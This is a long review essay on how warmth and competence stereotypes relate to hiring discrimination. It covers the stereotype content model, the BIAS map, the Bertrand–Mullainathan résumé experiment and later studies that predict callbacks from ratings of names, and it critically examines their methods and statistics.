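# How Stereotypes Affect Hiring and Performance Evaluations, by People and by Software

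## Warmth, competence and the measurement of hiring discrimination

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are typically like. Hiring discrimination is the unequal treatment of job applicants because of the group they belong to, or seem to belong to. Social psychologists have studied stereotypes mostly by asking people to rate groups on questionnaires, while economists and sociologists have studied hiring discrimination mostly by sending employers fictitious applications and counting the replies. Stereotypes and hiring discrimination ought to be connected, since an employer reading résumés knows little about the applicants and may well rely on beliefs about their groups. Yet Veit, Arnu and colleagues (2021), in *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination*, found that researchers had seldom applied psychologists' models of stereotypes to hiring, except in work on gender.

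### The stereotype content model

In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argued that stereotypes of different groups differ mainly in two judgements, warmth and competence. Psychologists had long treated prejudice as a single quantity, the degree to which a group was disliked. According to their theory, the stereotype content model, people who meet strangers want to know what the strangers intend towards them and whether they are able to carry it out. They judge intentions by warmth, which covers friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and ability by competence, which covers skill, intelligence and efficiency.

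The model also explains where these judgements come from. People infer competence from status, so they assume that members of a group with prestigious, well-paid jobs are able. They see a group as ill-intentioned, and therefore cold, if it seems to take jobs, money or power from others, and as warm if it doesn't compete. Since a group can have high status and compete, or low status and not compete, the model predicts that many groups will be seen as high on one dimension and low on the other.

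To test this, Fiske and her co-authors had 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rate the competence and warmth of 23 groups from 1 to 5. The questionnaire asked how American society views each group, so the scores describe a shared stereotype more than private opinion. Among the students, a cluster that included rich people, Asians and Jews averaged 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth. Elderly people fell into a cluster with housewives and disabled people that averaged 2.49 for competence and 3.62 for warmth. A second study, with 148 students, added groups to which the respondents mostly belonged, such as middle-class people and Christians. These scored high on both dimensions (3.78 for competence and 3.79 for warmth), while poor people, homeless people and welfare recipients scored low on both (1.97 and 2.42). Depending on the sample, between about a third and just over half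 of the groups fell into mixed clusters, which scored high on one dimension but not the other.

The prediction about status held up better than the one about competition. Across groups, average perceived status correlated with average perceived competence at .97 or .98 in all three samples, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Competition and warmth correlated at between −.53 and −.68, and the relation was weak within the answers of individual respondents (−.11 to −.31 on average). A correlation as high as .98 also suggests that the questionnaire may have measured one thing twice. To address this, Fiske and colleagues dropped education from the status scale in the second study, because it overlapped with intelligence on the competence scale, and the correlation stayed at .98. This removed the most obvious overlap, but someone who has just called a group's jobs prestigious could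 still call its members skilful without further thought.

In preliminary work, respondents rated Black Americans as a general category in the middle on both warmth and competence. When the researchers asked about subgroups, respondents put Black professionals in the competent but less warm cluster, and put poor Black people with poor White people and welfare recipients in the cluster low on both. This matters for research on hiring because, under the model, the stereotype an employer applies to a Black applicant depends on the social class the employer imagines.

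### From stereotype to behaviour: the BIAS map

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map* ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), extended the model from beliefs to actions. In their account, a stereotype arouses an emotion, which prompts an action that can be helpful or harmful, and active or passive. Active behaviour takes deliberate effort, such as protecting a group's members or harassing them. Passive behaviour takes less effort and intent, such as going along with people because it is convenient, or leaving them out. Perceived warmth determines whether active behaviour helps or harms, because another group's intentions call for a quick response. Perceived competence does the same for passive behaviour, because people seek the company of those who have something to offer and ignore those who do not.

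| Stereotype | Example group | Emotion | Active behaviour | Passive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class people | Admiration | Help | Association |
| Warm, not competent | Elderly people | Pity | Help | Neglect |
| Competent, not warm | Rich people | Envy | Harm | Association |
| Neither | Welfare recipients | Contempt | Harm | Neglect |

The main evidence is a telephone survey of 571 American adults about 20 groups, described in detail in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008). Respondents gave their opinions of how Americans treat each group, so the survey did not measure actual behaviour. Across the groups, warmth correlated at .73 with active help and −.55 with active harm, while competence correlated at .77 with passive help and −.68 with passive harm. Emotions mostly predicted the reported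 behaviour better than the stereotypes did. In two further experiments, students read about an invented immigrant group and answered questions about likely behaviour towards it. The pattern held, and the experiments show that changing the stereotype changes the answers, but they did not measure actual behaviour either.

Cuddy and her co-authors classify hiring decisions in more than one way on the map. They give failure to hire the members of a group as an example of passive discrimination. If so, perceived competence should determine who is hired, and employers will pass over groups they consider incompetent, even those they consider warm. But later in the same chapter, they list hiring and promoting as forms of active help, which should depend on perceived warmth. They also give hiring outsiders as domestic workers as an example of passive help.

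The ambiguity does not matter for groups with a uniformly good or bad stereotype, because both readings give the same prediction. For groups with mixed stereotypes, the predictions are opposite. If hiring is passive, elderly applicants should do badly and applicants from envied groups should do well; if it is active, the reverse should hold. The passive reading seems to fit an unanswered résumé better, since ignoring an application takes no effort and the employer may hardly notice doing it. A promotion usually requires someone to deliberately act on the candidate's behalf, so warmth might count for more there. Researchers who want to test the map on hiring have to decide beforehand which reading applies, because otherwise almost any result for a mixed group will fit.

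### Disputes about the dimensions

Psychologists agree more on the existence of two broad dimensions than on what each one includes. One criticism is that warmth combines pleasantness with honesty, when an employer could find an applicant charming and still not trust them with money. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (2016) splits the warmth dimension into warmth proper (friendly, empathetic) and morality (fair, honest). *Selective cultural adoption* (2024), a study of how far members of a majority adopt the culture of minorities, provides some support for this split. It found that perceived warmth and perceived morality were separately associated with adoption, about equally strongly, and that competence was more weakly associated with it.

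Competence has a similar problem. Many researchers prefer the term agency, which covers assertiveness and drive as well as ability. Cuddy and colleagues keep competence because a person can have a skill without exercising it. They also cite an earlier study in which people rated 300 trait words on all the rival labels, and two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variance. That result reasonably supports using two dimensions as a summary, but the summary is less useful for studying promotion, where an evaluator may consider a woman able and still find her too timid for the job, or too forceful for a woman.

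A more radical alternative is the ABC model of Alex Koch and co-authors, which starts from how people sort groups when nobody tells them which traits to use. According to *A systematic literature review of the stereotype content model* (2024), people sort by agency or socioeconomic success (A) and by conservative or progressive beliefs (B). Communion (C), which is close to warmth, emerges from a group's position on these two dimensions rather than being a dimension of its own. Questionnaires based on the model, such as the one in *Altruistic Giving Toward Refugees*, ask whether people are poor or wealthy, powerless or powerful, traditional or modern, religious or science-oriented. The review counted 34 articles that used the ABC model, against 598 for the stereotype content model.

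In 2021 the proponents of five competing models, including Fiske and Koch, published a joint paper, *Navigating the Social World*. They agreed on a "vertical" dimension of ability and assertiveness and a "horizontal" dimension of friendliness and morality, and accepted beliefs as a third dimension in some contexts. They concluded that which dimension comes first depends on the situation and on what "first" means. The relative weight of warmth and competence in hiring therefore has to be determined by experiment.

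### The correspondence experiment

Ordinary employment statistics cannot show whether employers discriminate. If Black workers earn less than White workers with the same schooling, the employer may have seen some difference between them that the survey did not record. Some researchers therefore trained pairs of actors, one from a minority and one White, to apply for the same jobs in person. But no two actors are exactly alike, and they know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave in the interview. A correspondence experiment replaces the actors with fictitious written applications that differ only in a sign of group membership. The researcher sends these to employers and counts the callbacks, meaning positive replies, which are usually invitations to interview.

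The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). They took real résumés that people in Boston and Chicago had posted on two job-search websites at least six months earlier, and removed the names and contact details. To avoid impersonating anyone, they used the Boston résumés for Chicago jobs and the Chicago résumés for Boston jobs, swapping in local schools and employers. They then sorted the résumés into a better and a weaker pool, and slightly improved the better ones by adding details such as a certificate, an honour or volunteer work.

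Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were far more common among babies of one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they thought a person with that name was. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were far more common among Black babies but which many people did not perceive as Black. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own phone number, with a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the matching race and sex.

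From July 2001, the researchers went through the ads for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in the Sunday *Boston Globe* and *Chicago Tribune*. They answered most of the ads with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Because the names were assigned at random, the same résumé sometimes went out as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's. Over thousands of applications, the two sets of candidates therefore had the same qualifications on average, and an employer who ignored names would have called both sets equally often.

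They did not. Of 2,435 résumés with White names, 9.65% brought a callback, or about 235. Of 2,435 with Black names, 6.45% did, or about 157. There are several ways to put the difference:

- The gap is 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 percentage points.
- The White rate divided by the Black rate is 9.65 ÷ 6.45 = 1.50, so White names received about 50% more callbacks.
- The Black rate divided by the White rate is 6.45 ÷ 9.65 = 0.67, so Black names received about a third fewer.

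Papers that cite the study sometimes misstate the second statement as "50% fewer callbacks for Black applicants", which would put the Black callback rate at 4.8%. Much of the later literature reports the callback ratio in the third form, with the group that may face discrimination on top and 1 meaning equal treatment. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 0.80 for Black names across eight North American experiments and quotes 0.68 from an earlier, larger review.

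The gap in callback rates between White and Black names was 2.7 percentage points in Chicago, where callbacks were scarcer, and about 4 in Boston, but the ratio was practically the same in both cities. In 83% of the ads, the employer called none of the fictitious applicants, which counts as equal treatment but is little evidence of the employer's attitude. Employers favoured the White applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience.

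### What the method leaves out

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiment. They measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages. Fewer interviews presumably lead to fewer offers, but the experiment did not measure how many fewer. It covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, and people who find work through friends and relatives may be treated differently. The résumés signaled race only through names, which some employers will have missed, and Black applicants whose names do not indicate their race may fare differently.

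A harder objection is that the names signal class as well as race. An employer may assume Latoya comes from a poor family and reject her for that. The stereotype content model lends this objection some support, since it places poor and professional Black people far apart. The names did skew somewhat by mothers' education. Of the White girls with names used in the experiment, 92% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 84% of all White girls. For Black girls, the corresponding figures were 61% and 70%.

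Bertrand and Mullainathan replied that if class explained the gap in callbacks, names given by better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each race. Instead, the correlation was negative in all four combinations of race and sex, from almost nothing for White men's names (−.03) to −.60 for Black men's names, though none of the four was statistically significant. If employers were mainly worried about background, a better address should also have helped Black applicants more than White ones, but it did not. These results are evidence against class as the whole explanation. The comparison of names is not a strong test, however, because each correlation rests on nine names or fewer, with only about 70 résumés for each male name. It also uses mothers' actual education, when what matters is the background that employers imagine.

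### Why employers discriminate

The method's largest gap is that it does not show the employer's reasons. Economists usually divide these into taste-based and statistical discrimination. Taste-based discrimination comes from a dislike of a group or a wish to avoid it, whether the employer's own or that of co-workers or customers. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses a belief about a group's average productivity to fill in what the résumé leaves out. Veit and colleagues point out that these two kinds closely match the psychologists' dimensions of warmth and competence. A belief that a group is less productive resembles a stereotype of low competence, and a wish to avoid a group resembles the response to one that seems cold.

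The match is useful but imprecise, because friendliness is part of a receptionist's work and honesty is part of a cashier's. An employer who rejects an applicant stereotyped as cold for such a job may be predicting performance, without any dislike. So even a clear finding that warmth stereotypes correlate with callbacks, as Gallo and colleagues report for names, would not establish that employers act on taste.

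Callback data can help test each explanation. If employers were deferring to prejudiced customers, the racial gap should be wider in jobs with more customer contact, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign of that. If employers were only guessing at missing information, the gap should shrink with stronger résumés, which leave less to guess. Instead, it grew. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise that chance could easily produce. When the researchers ranked résumés by a statistical prediction instead of their own judgement, Black applicants did gain clearly from better ones, though still less than White applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing models of discrimination explain their full set of results poorly.

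Part of the trouble may be that economists studying statistical discrimination often assumed that employers' beliefs are right on average. Aislinn Bohren and co-authors argued in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that beliefs about groups can be wrong, and that a researcher who overlooks this may mistake a false belief for dislike. The distinction matters because better information might correct a false belief but would do little about dislike. The stereotype content model gives a reason to expect such errors. If people infer competence from status, they will underrate any group whose status has been lowered by something other than ability, such as past discrimination by employers.

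## Predicting callbacks from how warm and competent a name sounds

If employers act on stereotypes that most people share, strangers' impressions of a name should predict how often employers respond to applicants who have it. Two studies tested this by asking people to rate names for warmth and competence, then comparing the ratings with callbacks from other researchers' earlier experiments. The psychologist Adrianna Jenkins and the economist Ming Hsu worked on both, so the later study is not a fully independent check on the earlier one.

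### Sharing ten dollars with a stranger

In *Predicting human behavior toward members of different social groups* (2018), Jenkins, Karashchuk and colleagues first asked 304 online participants to divide $10 between themselves and a recipient from one of 20 groups. Participants knew only one fact about the recipient, such as "Occupation: Lawyer" or "Nationality: Irish". The exchange rate varied, so that a dollar given away could be worth three to the recipient, or a dollar kept could be worth three to the participant. Another 251 people rated the groups on 31 traits, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate a warmth score and a competence score for each group.

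At an even exchange rate, participants gave homeless people an average of $5.05 and elderly people $4.91, but gave drug addicts only $1.85 and lawyers $1.70. Few people would hold lawyers and drug addicts in equal esteem, but both groups are commonly stereotyped as cold, so the result makes more sense if participants gave according to warmth.

To explain the choices, the researchers used a model from behavioural economics. It assumes that people care about the recipient's payoff as well as their own, and that how much they care depends on who is ahead. If *s* is what the participant ends up with and *o* is what the recipient ends up with, the value *U* of a division to the participant is:

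- *U* = α*o* + (1 − α)*s* when the participant has at least as much as the recipient (*s* ≥ *o*)
- *U* = β*o* + (1 − β)*s* when the participant has less (*s* < *o*)

Suppose that each dollar given away is worth three to the recipient. Giving $2.50 then leaves both people with $7.50. Up to that point the participant is ahead, and each dollar given lowers *s* by 1 and raises *o* by 3, so *U* changes by 3α − (1 − α), or 4α − 1. Giving is therefore worthwhile if α is above ¼. Past $2.50 the participant is behind, and giving more is worthwhile if β is above ¼. So α measures willingness to give up a lead, and β measures willingness to fall behind. Real choices are less clear-cut, and the researchers estimated the weights statistically.

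In the basic version of the model, α and β are the same for every recipient. In the version that fitted best, they depend on the warmth *W* and competence *C* of the recipient's group:

- α = a₀ + a₁*W* + a₂*C*
- β = b₀ + b₁*W* + b₂*C*

Warmth raised α, meaning that participants disliked having more than a warm recipient. Competence lowered β, meaning that they disliked having less than a competent one. Because the weights multiply sums of money, a stereotype has a larger effect when more money is at stake. The researchers also tried a version in which each stereotype adds a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the exchange rate, but it fitted the data less well.

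The basic model explained 46% of the variance in giving. It treats all groups alike, so that 46% can only reflect the exchange rate. Adding stereotypes raised the figure to 68%, explaining about two-fifths of what the exchange rate had left unexplained. The plotted fits are for the average share given to each group at each exchange rate, and one person's choice would be harder to predict. The model with stereotypes also predicted giving to groups left out of the fitting (R² = .61), and its weights from the first sample predicted the average gifts of 193 Berkeley students (R² = .70).

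In *Neural representations of others' traits predict social decisions*, Kobayashi, Kable and colleagues (2022) repeated the game with 32 people, who chose between an equal and an unequal split while in a brain scanner. When the unequal split favoured the participant, people chose it less often against warm recipients (r = −.60), and competence hardly mattered (−.09). When it favoured the recipient, people chose it less often for competent recipients (−.43), and warmth hardly mattered (−.11). Jenkins and Hsu were again among the authors, and the 20 groups were the same, but the pattern held despite a considerable change of design.

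### From the game to Canadian employers

For hiring, Jenkins and colleagues used a Canadian correspondence experiment by the economist Philip Oreopoulos. Its 44 names came from 12 combinations of sex and ethnic background, including English, Greek, Indian, Pakistani and Chinese names, and Chinese surnames with English first names. A new group of 119 people rated the names for warmth and competence. The researchers fitted a regression of response rates on the two ratings for some of the names, then used it to predict the response rates of the others. The ratings explained very roughly 20% to 35% of the variation among the names left out, depending on how many there were.

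Names that sounded warmer drew more responses. Sounding more competent reduced responses, as in the game, but only by about a third as much as warmth increased them. The researchers found a similar pattern in an American experiment that measured whether professors answered mentoring requests from prospective students, sent under 20 different names.

These results support the theory less strongly than the game does. The callback analysis is an ordinary regression without α or β, so it does not test whether employers care about being ahead or behind. It's hard to see what being ahead or behind would mean for an employer deciding whether to call an applicant.

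Leaving out one name at a time is also an easier test than it looks. When the researchers left out Emily Brown, they could still fit the regression to other English names, including Carrie Martin, Alison Johnson and Jill Wilson. If raters find English names warm, and employers favour English names for any reason, the regression will predict Emily Brown's callbacks fairly well. A stricter test would leave out every name from one ethnic group and predict that group's callbacks from its ratings alone. The researchers did leave out whole groups in the game.

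### The evidence from 21 experiments

Gallo and colleagues applied the idea to many more experiments. They started with 191 studies and collected callback rates for 592 signals of group membership from 21 North American correspondence experiments. Eight of these experiments varied the applicants' names and reported, or could supply, a callback rate for each name. They recruited 787 raters online, and an average of 86 raters scored each name from 0 to 100.

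Names that raters found warm also tended to strike them as competent, so Gallo and colleagues combined the two ratings into a single score. This score, the first principal component, amounts to how favourable an impression the name makes, and it captured 79% of the variation in the ratings. They then calculated the correlation between this score and callbacks in each experiment and pooled the results.

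| Rating of the name | Pooled correlation with callbacks | 95% confidence interval | p | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable impression | .33 | .03 to .66 | .03 | 11% |
| Warmth | .34 | .08 to .64 | .02 | 12% |
| Competence | .26 | −.06 to .58 | .09 | 7% |

The correlation of .33, squared, means that the impression a name makes explains about 11% of the variance in callback rates between names. Some of the other 89% is chance. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, each male name went out on only about 62 résumés on average. If such a name had a true callback rate of 8%, its observed rate would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, slightly more than the study's racial gap in callbacks. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation may well be stronger than .33.

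The 11% applies to names, however, not to individual applications. Whether a particular résumé gets a reply depends mostly on the vacancy, the competition and luck, and the name accounts for a far smaller share.

A bigger problem is that the results differ between experiments. All eight correlations were positive, but Gallo and colleagues attribute 83% of the variation in their size to real differences between the studies. The confidence interval in the table is for the average correlation. Their prediction interval for a single new experiment runs from −.40 to .81, so names that sound warm and competent could easily get more callbacks in the next experiment, but could conceivably get fewer. The study was also not preregistered, which leaves more room for choices made after seeing the data.

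Gallo and colleagues also describe the callback ratio of .798 for Black names as significantly below 1, but they report p = .07, which misses the usual threshold of .05. Their eight experiments therefore give a rather imprecise estimate of the gap that the ratings are supposed to predict. This is hardly a reason to doubt that employers discriminate, since the larger review they cite found a wider gap, with p below .001.

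### Signals other than names

For the experiments that used other signals, such as a disability, parenthood or a post as treasurer of a gay and lesbian alliance, Gallo and colleagues found no reliable relation between ratings and callbacks. Ratings explained about 3% of the differences between results. In two of the four studies of sexuality, a better impression went with more callbacks, and in the other two it went with fewer. The relation also changed direction from study to study for wealth and parenthood. Nationality, with 35 different signals, was one of the few categories with a positive relation.

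It is hard to say how strong this null result is, because the paper gives two different coefficients for it. The slope of callbacks on the favourable-impression score is .01 (p = .134) in the text but 1.16 (p = .12) in the results table, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 2.59. A 100-fold difference in units would reconcile the two coefficients, but the paper does not mention one.

The discrepancy affects how to interpret the result. The table gives a slope of 1.00 for names. If 1.16 is on the same scale, the relation for other signals is about as steep as for names but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If .01 is on that scale, there is practically no relation. Neither figure is statistically significant, but only .01 would suggest that warmth and competence stop mattering when the signal is something other than a name.

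There are ordinary reasons to expect a weak result here. Most of these experiments used only a few signals each, and raters hardly agreed in their ratings of some signals of sexuality and wealth. An employer can also miss a club membership near the bottom of a résumé more easily than a name at the top.

### Why competence changes sign

A competent-sounding name lowered an applicant's chances of a callback in the Canadian data but seemed to raise them in the pooled North American data. Different statistical methods explain part of this discrepancy. Jenkins and colleagues used a multiple regression, which compares names that differ in competence but are equally warm. The correlation of .26 in Gallo and colleagues' table does not hold warmth constant. The two ratings correlate at .78, so competent-sounding names usually sound warm too, and the apparent benefit of competence may be due to warmth.

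A rough calculation from the pooled figures suggests that it is. The correlation between competence and callbacks with warmth held constant is:

(.26 − .34 × .78) ÷ √((1 − .34²)(1 − .78²)) ≈ −.01

The same calculation for warmth, with competence held constant, gives about .23. These figures are only approximate because the three correlations come from separate analyses, but on these figures competence has no positive effect of its own. That is much closer to the 2018 result than the published correlations suggest. However, because the two predictors are correlated at .78, the standard error of each one's separate effect is about 1.6 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Eight experiments are too few to give reliable estimates under those conditions, so the slightly higher figure for warmth does not establish whether callbacks follow warmth or competence, the two readings of the BIAS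 map.

Players in the game have a reason to give less to people who seem competent, because those people also seem rich, and there is less point in giving money to a surgeon than to a homeless person. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that perceived wealth captures much of the variation in perceived competence, but they report that their results held when they controlled for it. An employer is in a different position, because an able employee benefits the firm.

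But this cannot explain the Canadian result, where the decision-makers were employers. The mix of names is a more likely explanation. Asians are stereotyped as competent but less warm. If Canadian employers passed over Chinese and Indian applicants for an unrelated reason, such as doubts about their English, a regression would link perceived competence to fewer callbacks, even if no employer held competence against anyone.

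The type of job may matter too. Gallo and colleagues split two American experiments by occupation and estimated separately how warmth and competence correlated with callbacks. In an experiment by Nunley and co-authors with recent graduates, names that sounded more competent got more callbacks, especially in jobs that needed advanced skills (a correlation of .83, compared with .48 in entry-level and sales jobs). In an experiment by Farber and co-authors, such names got slightly fewer callbacks in both types of job (−.20 and −.15). Only the .83 was statistically significant among the eight correlations in this exploratory analysis, so it justifies little more than running an experiment designed to test whether the type of job matters.

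### What else a name signals

People infer social class from a name, as well as warmth and competence. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 names from 11,530 Americans. Respondents assumed that people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. In one of the five surveys, respondents were told each person's degree. They still thought people with Black names were lower in class than people with White names and the same degree, although the gap was much smaller if the degree came from an Ivy League university.

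Names also suggest citizenship. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, had 4,026 people judge 600 names. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was White. They were more likely to think that someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English. Employers in the Canadian experiment might therefore have preferred Michelle Wang to Xiuying Zhang because they guessed where each grew up, without judging either to be warmer.

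How strongly a name signals race varies with class. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), earlier work by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found that people associate a name less strongly with a race if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. A researcher who compares high-status and low-status Black names may therefore be comparing names that sound less Black with names that sound more Black.

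A Black name can lower an employer's estimate of an applicant's schooling and income. Because people infer competence from status, it can also lower the competence rating. A correlation between competence ratings and callbacks may therefore reflect the class or race that people infer from the name.

### Whether the ratings add anything to race

One way to test whether a name's warmth matters in its own right is to compare names within a race. If it does, then among White women's names, the warmer-sounding ones should draw more callbacks. This test needs far more applications per name than most experiments have sent.

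Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They used 76 first names, 19 for each combination of race (Black or White) and sex. Within each of the four groups, they could not detect any effect of the particular first name on callbacks (the smallest of the four p-values was .24). They also could not detect an effect of the particular surname within either race.

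*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), a later analysis by the same economists, estimates how much contact rates differ between names after removing the variation that chance would produce. The standard deviation is about 1.0 percentage point across all 76 names and about 1.1 points across the four groups. The second figure can exceed the first only because both are estimates. They conclude that race and sex explain nearly all the variation between names, which leaves very little for ratings of warmth and competence to explain within a group.

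This is the strongest evidence against treating the ratings as an independent cause of callbacks, but it has limits. With about 1,100 applications per name, each name's contact rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment could have missed differences of half a point. The researchers also chose names whose holders were more than 90% Black or more than 90% White. Ratings might matter more in a setting like the Canadian one, where the names Min Liu, Jennifer Li and Lukas Minsopoulos differ in many ways.

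Kline and co-authors also take their result as evidence that employers are not responding to class. They cite a finding by Crabtree and co-authors that perceived class varies about as much within a race as between races, and reason that if class mattered, names of the same race should have drawn different responses. The published version of Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues' paper supports this argument less. It shows a wide range of perceived class within each race, but most White names do not overlap with most Black ones. An employer could rank nearly all the White names in an experiment above nearly all the Black ones on class alone.

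Stereotypes could still be the employer's reason. An employer who sees the name Lakisha, infers that the applicant is Black and concludes that she is less reliable would treat every distinctively Black name the same way. Race would then predict callbacks perfectly, even though a stereotype caused the gap. Average ratings cannot show whether this is happening, because with only two racial groups, anything that differs between them will correlate with the gap. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, a panel of ten volunteers found the Black names less familiar than the White ones and read them as lower in status in 56% of ratings, compared with none for the White names. Either difference could "predict" callbacks in the same sense that warmth does.

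It is better to measure the beliefs of the people who make the decisions. In *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, Abel and Burger (2023) recruited 1,500 Americans to act as employers. Participants first judged a set of names, for example by estimating how many out of ten people with each name were Black. They then chose between pairs of real workers, identified by first name, who had transcribed receipts in an earlier study. Participants earned a bonus if they picked the more productive worker.

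When participants were certain from a name that a worker was Black, they thought the worker was 29 percentage points less likely to be responsible, and 26 points less likely to be trustworthy, than when they were certain the worker was White. They also estimated the worker's productivity to be 25% lower, when the real difference was 9%. They were 29.6 points less likely to hire a worker they took to be Black. Controlling for beliefs about productivity reduced this gap to 21.3 points, and controlling instead for beliefs about traits such as responsibility reduced it to 20.3. Controlling for both sets of beliefs, along with perceived age and education, reduced it to 13.1.

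So beliefs about the worker predicted hiring even after accounting for perceived race, and together they accounted for a little more than half of the gap. This doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the gap, because someone who dislikes Black workers may also be more willing to call them irresponsible. Choosing between first names is also much less like real hiring than responding to a résumé is. Still, the differences in belief are far larger than those in Gallo and colleagues' ratings, where Black and White names were only 2 to 7 points apart on a 100-point scale. The two studies asked different questions, and raters may be reluctant to call a Black name cold when asked directly. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreements between raters. Abel and Burger found that when two people judged the same name, the one who thought it more likely to belong to a Black person also tended to expect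 lower productivity.

### Differences between employers

How much employers discriminate varies a great deal from one company to another. Kline and colleagues found that companies contacted about 25% of applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is about 9% of the Black rate, much smaller than in most earlier experiments. The standard deviation of the gap across companies was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

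The 11% of variance is of little help in predicting the result of a single application. When about 24% of applications draw a contact and names differ by a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the choice of name accounts for about 0.05% of the variance in whether a single application succeeds. That is too little for anyone to predict what will happen to one applicant from the warmth of a name. The harm can still be real, because a Black applicant who needs many applications to find work faces the 9% penalty each time.

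A shared stereotype also cannot easily explain why companies differ. A name's ratings are the same at every company, so they can predict which applicants are at a disadvantage but not at which companies. Kline and colleagues found that industry explained about half of the differences between companies, and that racial gaps were larger in sectors where jobs involve more social interaction. This pattern would make sense if employers hired for warmth in customer-facing jobs and thought Black applicants less warm, but it would make equal sense if they were deferring to prejudiced customers. Racial gaps were also much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment, which suggests that a company's procedures can limit the influence of its recruiters' beliefs.

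For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. The callback gap between Black and White men was 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. Gaps were largest in jobs that required analytical and interpersonal skills and little routine work, where employers have to rely more on judgement than on tests or certificates.

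Braun and colleagues also added credentials to randomly chosen résumés. In jobs with little room for judgement, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between White men and other applicants by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills together narrowed it by 3.7, enough to close it. In jobs with a lot of room for judgement, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. This pattern would arise if employers fell back on stereotypes when they had no firm criteria. But the researchers did not collect ratings of warmth or competence, and their own model explains the pattern without stereotypes. It assumes only that employers judge minority applicants less accurately when they judge by impression.

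## Adding signs of warmth and competence to job applications

If employers turn down minority applicants because they assume them to be cold or incompetent, evidence of warmth or competence in those applicants' applications should help them and narrow the gap. Researchers can test this by adding such evidence to some applications at random, but not by correlating name ratings with callbacks. Two teams, one in Sweden and one in five other European countries, have run such experiments and found rather different results.

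### Hassan and Eric in Sweden

Agerström, Björklund and colleagues (2012), in *Warm and competent Hassan = cold and incompetent Eric*, sent 5,636 applications from fictitious men to Swedish employers. The 3,325 vacancies ranged from cleaning and construction to nursing and accountancy. A computer program randomly gave each applicant a Swedish-sounding or Arabic-sounding name, and randomly chose the paragraphs in which he described himself. One of the researchers, Carlsson (2013), in *Warmth and competence in implicit stereotypes and discrimination*, gives an example of each kind of paragraph:

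- **Warm:** The applicant is "a warm and social person who gets along great with others", and does some charity work.
- **Cold:** He says what he thinks "straight out", often prefers to work alone, and has former colleagues who would probably call him "a bit stubborn".
- **Competent:** He is "hardworking and tenacious", handles stress well and always gets the job done.
- **Incompetent:** He likes working but wants energy left for his spare time, and being the best at work is not important to him.

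There were three versions of each paragraph. In a pre-test, 84 students rated the paragraphs, and the ratings differed strongly in the intended directions. Warm paragraphs also made the writer seem slightly less competent, and competent ones slightly less warm. The competence paragraphs were mostly about effort, so they probably tested work ethic more than ability. Even the "incompetent" applicants had relevant qualifications.

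Applicants with Swedish names received about 50% more invitations to interview than applicants with Arab names, according to The Local's *Swedish study confirms foreign name CV bias* (2013). Self-descriptions that conveyed warmth and competence helped both groups. Swedish applicants did worse only if they seemed both cold and incompetent. Arab applicants gained nothing detectable from seeming only warm or only competent, but seeming both raised their invitations by 40%. They then received almost as many invitations as Swedish applicants who seemed cold and incompetent, and chance could explain the remaining difference. In every other comparison, Swedish applicants had a statistically significant advantage.

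Carlsson interprets this to mean that employers doubted both the warmth and the competence of Arab applicants, so removing one doubt still left the other. He considers general dislike of Arabs an unlikely explanation because the pattern is so specific. But the evidence for the pattern is weak, because the test of whether combining signs of warmth and competence mattered more for Arab applicants than for Swedish ones was only marginally significant.

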